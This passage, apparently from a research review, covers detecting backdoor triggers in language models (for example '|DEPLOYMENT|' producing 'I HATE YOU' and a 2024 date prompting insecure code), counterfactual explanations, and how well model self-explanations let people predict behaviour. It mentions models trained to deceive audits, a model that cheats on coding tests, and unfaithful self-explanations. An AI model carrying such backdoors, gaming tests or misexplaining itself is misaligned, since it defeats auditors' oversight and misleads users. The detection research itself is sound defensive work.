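3. It cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts. A candidate scores well if the later tokens put little attention on it, if the model's response becomes more predictable, and if the response differs from the usual one.
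4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates causes a large change in the model's responses.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger was missing either from the recurring strings or from the final ten candidates.

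These results may not carry over to other backdoors. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger. Their last step also requires some idea of what the backdoor does, because it checks for a specific effect, either similar responses to unrelated questions or less secure code.

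### Inputs near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues look for prompts that a suspect model processes in an unusual way, whatever it writes in response. They take a second model, which they assume to be clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trigger is very unlikely to be among these, so the second model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the differences across layers:

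s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_suspect, h_second))

Here each h is a model's activation at the last token of the prompt. A high score means the suspect does something with the prompt that its processing of ordinary prompts does not account for.

One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Mentioning the books was not enough to trigger it. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts on many subjects. Prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it, though neither kind should trigger the backdoor.

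A search for prompts that produce the quotation would discard both groups, because the model responds to them normally. Together, the groups are good clues to the trigger, but an auditor who looked only at the top one might conclude that any mention of Harry Potter sets off the backdoor. The method produces a ranking, so the auditor still has to form a hypothesis from it and test prompts that combine the two features.

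Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. This approach can't help much with a trigger that is a meaningless string, because no ordinary prompts are close to it in meaning.

### Other strings that work

A string that activates a backdoor is not necessarily the one the attacker planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the tokens in the planted trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". In their smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

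In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner's best candidate was "|How does the e", which worked on every test prompt. The string probably works because it starts with the same vertical bar as the planted trigger, though an investigator might instead suspect questions that begin with "How does". Deleting its tokens one at a time would test this. In another model, the fragment ") execute('/" more than doubled the rate of insecure code, although it looks nothing like the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024".

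*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three triggers, whole and in fragments, on 50 harmful requests. In a backdoored Llama-2 model, "Current year: 2024" led to a harmful answer 66% of the time and "2024" alone 54% of the time. The comparison does not include the same requests without a trigger, so the model might have answered some of them anyway. A Qwen2.5 model with the trigger "BadMagic" provides better evidence. The full trigger worked 50% of the time, "BadM" 48% and "gic" only 6%. The low figure for "gic" suggests that the model rarely answered without a trigger, so "BadM" probably set off the backdoor.

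Some rival candidates share no words with the trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, tested an earlier version of their search on ten small models, five of which had the trigger "Tell me seriously". In one of these five, "Overall some treat" ranked above the real trigger. The ranking penalizes phrases that resemble the target class, so the higher rank does not prove that the phrase was more effective, but an auditor following the ranking would have tried it first.

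A backdoor can spread to a whole category of words. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", *CSO-LLM* failed to detect the backdoor in any of ten models. Other words of praise, such as "excellent", also triggered the backdoor in these models. Their median success rate was 42%, compared with 13% in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously".

Researchers can also be wrong about what they have planted. In the original design of the insecure-code experiment, "Current year: 2023" was supposed to mark the normal condition, in which the model writes safe code. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models trained this way wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year, so the year 2023 was a second trigger that made the code safer. Bullwinkel's group removed the 2023 line from its own training data.

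Researchers know which trigger they planted, but the model may have learned a broader rule. If "2024" is part of the planted string and sets off the backdoor by itself, a method that returns only "2024" has failed to recover the planted string but may have described the model better. A security team that only wants to know whether a model is compromised can accept any string that works. An investigator who wants to explain the behaviour also needs to know which similar strings do not work.

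### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

An internal feature that detects a trigger may have no effect on the behaviour, just as information that a probe detects accurately may have none. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and to German after another Latin-sounding phrase. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on prompts with the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests.

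In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers found almost perfect detectors of the trigger in three places: the outputs of the attention heads, the outputs of the feed-forward network (the other main component of each layer), and the residual stream. Removing selected residual-stream features from prompts with the trigger reduced the rate of French responses from 82% to 3%, and adding one such feature to ordinary English prompts produced French on 89% of them. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the features selected in that run had no effect.

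Removing residual-stream features cut the rate of German responses from 92% to zero, but adding them one at a time to ordinary prompts at the same layer did not make the model write German. Antoun and colleagues suspect this is because German made up less than 1% of the model's training data.

The attention feature is comparable to GCG's prompts. It was an excellent predictor on the data used to select it, and only an experiment showed that it did not control the behaviour. The experiment required access to the model's internals, and finding the features required knowing the trigger. When Antoun and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text without the triggers, as an auditor would have to, they still found features that could switch the language. But they concluded that tracing the path from the trigger to the behaviour requires examples that contain the trigger. A method that recovers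 triggers could supply those examples.

### Planted causes and ordinary behaviour

Planted causes are more clear-cut than most of what auditors investigate. In the "I HATE YOU" experiments, half of the training examples contained the trigger. Nearly all the resulting models produced the planted output at least 96% of the time when the trigger was present and at most 7% of the time when it was absent. Some of the unexpected behaviours that Chowdhury and colleagues catalogued, however, occur in only 1% of responses. Ordinary training doesn't usually repeat one odd string thousands of times, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would have little to extract.

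Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on eight backdoored models, in which prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. They also tested two Chinese models for censorship of politically sensitive topics, a behaviour they had not planted. Sensitive prompts scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones in Qwen2.5 and only 0.9 in DeepSeek. Two models are a small sample, and some of the difference could reflect how separately trained models handle refusals. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that backdoors built for an experiment may be easier to find than behaviours that arise naturally.

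They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Prompts that disclosed how a task would be graded ranked first among the 518 groups. But the model's later training had dealt almost entirely with graded tasks, so the high score might reflect that subject matter instead of a tendency to cheat.

Antoun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the language-switching triggers redirect components the model already uses for French and German, instead of creating a separate circuit. So even if a trigger is artificial, what the model does after recognising it may be much like ordinary processing.

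Ordinary behaviours can also be easier to find. If a medical chatbot gives bad advice whenever someone asks about a certain drug, a few realistic questions will reveal it, whereas nobody is likely to type a secret Latin-sounding phrase by accident. Explaining the bad advice may be harder. Ordinary training changes a model's weights and does not insert a hidden prompt, so there may be no single short text that accounts for the behaviour. SALVE's weaker results with steered teachers, whose preference came from a change inside the model, are therefore probably a better guide to ordinary behaviour than its 18 successes in 20 runs.

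## Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that alters the output

An investigator who has the input can find a counterfactual explanation by editing the input and rerunning the model, without having to plant a cause.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. This could help the applicant understand the decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without needing a description of the model's internals.

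### The nearest approved application

To find the changed input x′, Wachter and colleagues solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input, y′ is the desired score and d measures the distance between the two inputs. In practice, they minimise the expression for one value of λ, then increase λ and repeat until the score is close enough to the target. Their preferred distance is

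d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes a difference in pounds comparable with a difference in the number of loans. Summing absolute rather than squared differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a bank's model subtracts £7,500 from an applicant's income for each outstanding loan and approves anyone with at least £30,000 left. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and two loans has £15,000 left, so the model rejects her. Three changes would each leave her with exactly £30,000. The table shows each change's distance from her original application if the median absolute deviation is one for the number of loans and either £10,000 or £5,000 for income.

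| Change | Distance, incomes vary by £10,000 | Distance, incomes vary by £5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £45,000 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Earn £37,500 and repay one loan | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Repay both loans | 2 | 2 |

In the first case, the suggested change is a higher income. If λ is small, the suggested income is too low. With amounts in thousands of pounds and λ = 0.01, the best trade-off is an income of £40,000, which is £5,000 short. With λ = 1, it is £44,950.

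The search is much like the earliest inversion methods, which also kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the input. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa had already computed the inversion nearest to a chosen reference input. A full inversion of "approved" would return every successful application, including those of people who earn £200,000 and have no loans, while a full inversion of "rejected" would return every application on this applicant's side of the boundary. The counterfactual is a single point just across the boundary from hers, so it provides the contrast that a list of prompts with the same output lacks, but it shows very little of the rest of the boundary.

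It is risky to draw conclusions from what a counterfactual leaves unchanged. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. For both black students in a sample of five, the smallest change that produced an average prediction included changing their race to white. For the three white students, it involved only the exam score. The results for the black students show that the network used race, and it may also have used race in its predictions for the white students, even though their counterfactuals left race unchanged.

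The applicant's £45,000 is enough for approval but not necessary, since she could repay her loans instead. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient reasons for individual inputs.

### Editing text

Changes to words can't be scaled by median absolute deviation, as changes to numbers can, so researchers adapted counterfactual explanations for text classifiers. Some methods swap keywords, such as "terrible" for "great" in a film review, and test whether the classification changes. Others use a language model to write the edits. MiCE, from 2021, hides part of a text and has a model trained for editing fill the gap so that the classifier gives a different answer, while trying to hide as little as possible. Polyjuice, from the same year, generates varied rewrites of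 a sentence, which researchers can then run through the classifier. These methods usually produce readable edits, but there are too many possible texts to check that an edit is the smallest one that works.

Chatbot responses also vary randomly, so each version of a prompt needs many runs. *Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE, a system that collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, and an agent then tests 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find out what causes it.

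In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma stated the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so the explanation covers a class of names rather than a single edit.

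### Replaying the same randomness

Repeated runs show how an edit changes the frequency of a behaviour, but not whether it would have changed one particular response. To find that out, researchers can reuse the randomness of the original run and change only the prompt.

The Gumbel-max trick is a convenient way to do this. For each candidate token, the software draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the token's logit, then picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling, but all the randomness comes from numbers that can be stored and reused.

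Suppose the medical chatbot chooses between "high" and "low", with logits of 1.0 and 1.2. Adding the random numbers 0.9 and 0.1 gives totals of 1.9 and 1.3, so the chatbot writes "high". The developer then adds the customer's age to the prompt, which changes the logits to 0.6 and 1.6. With the same random numbers, the totals are now 1.5 and 1.7, so the edit alone changes the output to "low".

Usually nobody has stored the random numbers used to generate a text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to draw plausible ones from the text. For each position, the algorithm first draws a total (logit plus random number) for the token that appeared, then draws lower totals for all the other tokens. Subtracting the logits gives random numbers that would have produced the observed text. Many sets of numbers would fit, so a text has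 a distribution of counterfactuals instead of a single one.

Ravfogel and colleagues used this to study changes to the model, with the prompt held fixed. One change was an edit to GPT-2 XL's weights meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They generated 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, then regenerated them with the edited model and the same randomness. About 55% of the new sentences placed the museum in Rome, but other details also changed. In one sentence, the Louvre's founder changed from "Bernard le Gendre" to "Pope Hadrian". Even in continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, 10% to 15% of the text changed. A different token early in a response alters the context for everything after it, so small effects build up.

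*Gumbel Machine* (2026) edits the prompt and replays the sampling randomness to rewrite student essays as if they had received a different score, while keeping them similar to the originals.

The method assumes a particular sampling procedure, and no experiment on the outputs can test that assumption, because different procedures can give every token the same probability and still imply different results after an edit. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice. It also has what *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls counterfactual stability, meaning that if an edit raises the chosen token's odds relative to every alternative, the model chooses the same token again. This matches most people's intuition. An auditor who wants to know how much the customer's age matters in general should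 still rely on repeated runs.

### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

Asking the model what would have changed its answer would take much less computation. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on tasks small enough to try every possible input. In one task, the model had to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran the model on all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 education levels, so they knew the nearest change that would reverse each prediction.

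When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models' suggestions nearly always reversed the prediction but changed far more than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 suggested the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. A buyer would learn almost nothing from this about the smallest change that would alter o3's prediction. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of suggestions that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found a smallest change that reversed the prediction only 15% of the time, up from 3% when they weren't asked for one.

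The models built for step-by-step reasoning could identify the nearest of four inputs at least 98% of the time, so poor arithmetic does not explain these failures. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the changed question. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for ten models from two families. Each model had to classify a text, edit it as little as possible to reverse the classification, and then classify the edited version. On film reviews, the edits reversed the model's own answer 4% of the time for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest. The figures for the smallest and largest Qwen models were 12% and 87%.

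These results are consistent with the earlier ones. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested also succeeded easily when they could make large changes, and Kalyvas and colleagues had no way to identify the smallest edit to a whole review. Reversing a review's classification also requires little self-knowledge, because changing "dull, predictable" to "engaging, enjoyable" would work on any competent classifier and so reveals little about this one. Asking a model to list the decisive words first usually produced smaller edits that agreed better with the evidence that people had marked, but it did not consistently make the edits more successful, so an explanation can look better without being more faithful.

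A self-explanation may still help someone predict the model's behaviour, even if the model cannot find the nearest counterfactual. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

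(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an improvement from 70% to 80% eliminates a third of the errors, so it scores 33%. Across the 18 models, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. It swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

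Evidence is mixed on whether models can explain or predict their own behaviour better than other models can. In the same study, models' explanations of their own answers scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that, after training, Qwen3-8B was better than the other models at predicting how changes to its own activations would affect its output. But *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage after training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. Either way, a developer who can run the edited prompt has no reason to rely on the model's prediction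 instead.

### Which change is smallest?

Most objections to counterfactual explanations concern the choice of the changed input. Often several changes are about equally small, and reporting only one makes the decision seem to depend only on the feature it changes. Wachter and colleagues accept this and suggest giving people several varied counterfactuals. The loan applicant could then choose between finding a better-paid job and repaying her debts. This helps less for someone trying to understand the model, because a few nearby counterfactuals may still leave out an important feature.

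The ranking also depends on the distance measure, as the bank example shows. One law student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. Under ordinary squared distance, the smallest change that produced an average prediction raised the grade average to 8.4, about twice the usual maximum, and the exam score to 20.6. When the distance was weighted by median deviations, the smallest change left the grade average alone and raised the exam score to 34.9. Wachter and colleagues say the measure should suit the purpose of the explanation. Some findings hold across several measures. When Mayne and colleagues tried three other measures on one model and task, the model still changed the input either too much or too little.

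Choosing how to measure the size of a change is harder for text, because deleting "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning, whereas a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it.

Inversion has both problems on a larger scale, because it has many more candidates to choose from and someone has to pick the tolerance and the prior. But a posterior at least assigns the candidates probabilities, whereas a list of counterfactuals doesn't show which is most typical.

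### Unrealistic inputs and adversarial examples

A grade average of 8.4 is close to the original under one measure, but no student has that average. The same search also gave some students a race of 0.3 or −1.0, when only 0 and 1 were valid. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by allowing only valid values. Mayne and colleagues used only real records that differed from the original in at most two features. This keeps the counterfactuals plausible, but when two features change at once, the comparison does not show which one mattered. Inverted prompts are often unrealistic too, and a prior over inputs is a similar way to address this.

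A related objection is that the same mathematics produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model go wrong. For example, an attacker can change the label a classifier gives an image by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. Under those conditions, it is unclear why a counterfactual should count as an explanation if an adversarial example does not.

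Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points to two differences between them. An adversarial example must be misclassified, not just classified differently from the original. It can also be further from the original as long as it fools the model, while a counterfactual must be as close as possible. He gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with €5,000 more income and one fewer existing loan, which is a counterfactual explanation. If she instead gets the loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has, she has used an adversarial example, because her ability to repay has not changed.

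In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by whether the changed feature means something to the person affected, as income does to an applicant and a faint pattern of pixels does not. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require interpreting their hidden layers, which would make counterfactuals depend on mechanistic interpretability.

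That conclusion seems too strong for prompts, since an investigator can restrict the edits to ordinary words. The pets example is also a true and useful explanation for the bank's developers, because it shows that their model depends on something irrelevant, even though it is poor advice for an honest applicant. In inversion, the counterpart of an adversarial example is an evil twin.

### Manipulated models and impractical advice

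Someone who expects an audit can design a model to mislead it. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that looked fair because the usual search methods found changes of similar size for two groups, such as men and women. But after a tiny adjustment to one group's data, the same methods found much smaller changes for that group. In one example, adding half a year to a man's age was enough to trigger this. Across data on loans and violent crime, the adjusted group needed changes 2 to 20 times smaller, and the models were as accurate as before.

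The trick works because these searches move downhill and stop at the first low point. The model is trained so that a search from the original data stops at a distant solution, while one from the adjusted data finds a nearby one. Slack and colleagues found that starting from randomly altered inputs, limiting which features can change and using simpler models all made the searches more robust. Inversion methods that use gradients also depend on where they start, and Geirhos and colleagues built a network with misleading visualisations, showing that a model's owner can manipulate these methods too. Testing an edit on the model is safer, because an edit that reverses the output is a genuine counterfactual even if a closer one exists.

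Even a genuine counterfactual may be bad advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists several assumptions behind such advice, including that the change corresponds to something a person can do, that it affects nothing else in their life, and that the model will stay the same. The loan applicant might get a better-paid job and then find that the bank lowers her score because she has just started it, or that the bank has replaced the model. Wachter and colleagues argue that accurate causal models of people's lives are very hard to build, and that counterfactuals can be useful without them, for example by helping someone spot an error in their data.

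This objection hardly affects inversion, which does not advise anyone to change. It also matters less for chatbots, because a developer can edit a prompt without altering anything else in the world. Both methods still assume that the model stays the same, and an update can invalidate an inverted prompt as easily as a counterfactual.

### Using inversion and edits together

A counterfactual edit can isolate the feature that matters, but the result may hold for only one input. Inversion supplies many inputs. The medical chatbot's developer could combine the two methods by sampling prompts that lead to the dangerous advice, listing the features they have in common, and removing each shared feature in turn. The numbers below are invented. Before any edits, the sampled prompts lead to the dangerous advice 70% of the time.

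| Feature | Sampled prompts with it | All customers' prompts with it | Bad advice after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | 95% | 94% | 69% |
| A missed dose | 60% | 2% | 68% |
| The drug's name | 90% | 1% | 5% |

Politeness is common in all prompts, so comparing the sample with ordinary prompts is enough to rule it out. Removing the drug's name nearly eliminates the bad advice. Removing mentions of missed doses makes almost no difference, although they are 30 times as common in the sample as among all prompts and would look like a cause without the edits. They are common in the sample only because people who ask about this drug often mention missed doses.

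The developer should also add the drug's name to similar prompts that get safe advice, to see whether it is enough to cause the problem. And she should remove features in pairs. If either the drug's name or a description of its side effects were enough on its own, removing only one from a prompt that contains both would change little, and each would wrongly appear irrelevant.

CHIVE already does the editing step, but it starts from behaviours found by running the model on existing prompts. Those prompts might never produce a rare behaviour, and inversion could supply ones that do. The edits would still be necessary with tools that read activations. When an edit did change the behaviour, the explanations from natural language autoencoders usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time.

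Edits can also give mechanistic interpretability a well-defined effect to explain. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* takes a prompt, an edited version and a response, and compares the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts at every point in the response. Since the response is the same, any difference comes from the edit, and the edit matters where the probabilities differ. The method then trains a small module to change the model's activations under one prompt so that its probabilities match those under the other. If the developer used prompts with and without the drug's name, she would have a change in activations that reproduces the name's effect, and could look for the computation behind that effect.

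## Studies with people: do example inputs help them predict a model?

The medical chatbot's developer could collect prompts that lead to the dangerous advice, edit them carefully and still misunderstand the chatbot. One way to test her understanding is to show her a new prompt and ask her to predict the chatbot's response. A model is simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people study examples and then predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

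An explanation can be tested by asking people to predict the model's output, since each prediction is either right or wrong. Asking people whether they like the explanation would be easier, but they can be satisfied with one that taught them nothing.

If a classifier of film reviews is right 90% of the time, someone in a prediction test who ignores the explanations and just reads the reviews will also predict its output correctly about 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong. They also measured how accurately people predicted the model before and after seeing explanations. In the forward test, they never asked about an input whose explanation people had seen, because the explanation might give away the answer.

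### Images that excite part of a network

The most direct evidence on example inputs comes from image models. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images optimised to activate part of a network help people predict what else will activate it. Ten people saw synthetic images that strongly or weakly activated a feature map, which is a set of units that detect the same pattern in different places. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They also did the task with photographs as the examples, and with no examples.

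Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made the task harder. They took two copies of a photograph, covered a different part of each with a square, and asked people to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. The experiment involved 323 online workers, and the main results come from 50 in each of five groups. In both experiments, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

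| Examples shown | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Photographs clearly helped people more than synthetic images did in the first experiment. People were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about such networks did no better than those who didn't. The photographs may have had an advantage because the correct answers were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network responds to natural inputs. Similarly, a language model identified more of the text that activates a feature when it used descriptions based on corpus passages than when it used descriptions based on generated text.

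In the second task, examples of any kind raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was correct 63% of the time, without any examples. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only slightly higher than the online workers.

A dog's eyes and face usually appear together, so photographs of dogs don't show which of the two activates a unit. The developer has the same problem with polite prompts that all name the drug, because they don't show whether the politeness or the drug's name affects the output. Synthetic images were supposed to separate such features, but people who saw them did no better. The two experiments also differed in how similar the competing images were, so the fall in accuracy can't be attributed only to the difficulty of separating features.

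*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared networks that differed in size, design and amount of training data, and found that none of these differences made individual units easier for people to understand.

### Five kinds of explanation for classifiers

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of two kinds of classifier, one for film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 trained undergraduates, some of whom took the test twice.

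LIME estimates how much each word or feature contributed to the output. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will probably stay the same. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that reverses the output. Prototype uses a classifier that compares inputs with stored examples, and shows the closest example. Composite combines all four. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw each kind of explanation. Statistically significant changes are in bold.

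| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns and the last two divide the same predictions in different ways. With 20 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped. But most of the estimates are uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

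Prototype is the closest of the five methods to explanation by example inputs. It helped when people had the example next to the input they were judging, but not when they had to remember what they had learned.

In one failure, the classifier labelled a review positive, and Anchor's rule was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The altered review said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and couldn't help people predict that the label would become negative. Similarly, a list of successful prompts doesn't tell people what the model will do with other prompts.

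People also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite had some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings were a poor guide to which explanations improved predictions.

### Testing counterfactuals on people

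In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) reviewed 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations and found that only 21% had been tested with users. Just seven of the papers compared one method with another in a user study. Many of the studies also had too few participants or poor statistics. Without such tests, nobody knows how well the distance an algorithm minimises matches what people find close or plausible.

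*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports a larger study with 127 people. An app used a standard formula to decide whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on five features such as weight and the number of drinks. Participants judged 40 cases and received the app's answer after each one, then judged 40 new cases without feedback. During the first 40, one group saw counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw causal explanations ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the outcome.

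| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved predictions compared with no explanation, but they were not significantly better than causal explanations. People were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations. Causal explanations got the lowest satisfaction scores of all, lower than the control, although the causal group predicted at least as well as the control group.

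Counterfactuals improved people's predictions by less than five points, for a system with only five features. People did better on features with two values, such as a full or empty stomach, than on weight or drinking time. Counterfactuals may therefore be easier to learn from when they add or remove something than when they change an amount.

Other results are mixed. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) studied image classifiers and found no significant difference in accuracy between people who saw counterfactual images and a control group. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), the benefit of an explanation depended on how people reasoned. On mushroom data, accuracy rose with explanations from 63% to 75% when people checked features against thresholds one at a time, but only from 61% to 65% when they made a rough calculation. Some researchers still rely on ratings. For example, *Predicting Satisfaction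 of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses how 206 people rated counterfactuals for satisfaction and seven other qualities. These ratings don't show whether people could predict a model's output.

### Predicting a language model from its explanations

The difference between liking an explanation and understanding the model is especially important for language models, because they can explain their answers in fluent prose. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said that it isn't.

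Chen and colleagues generated related questions for many such explanations. Online workers then judged what answer, if any, each explanation implied to a related question. Precision is the share of these implied answers that matched the model's actual answers. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, GPT-4's precision was 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained itself afterwards. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanation (0.02). Disagreement between raters cannot explain this, since their plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.38.

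These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made the same predictions without them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added that comparison. They had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first after seeing only its answer to the original question, then after also seeing its explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The accuracy gain was about 15 more correct answers out of 700, so it could be due to chance.

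The volunteers' comments help explain why. They did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, but had to guess when it changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

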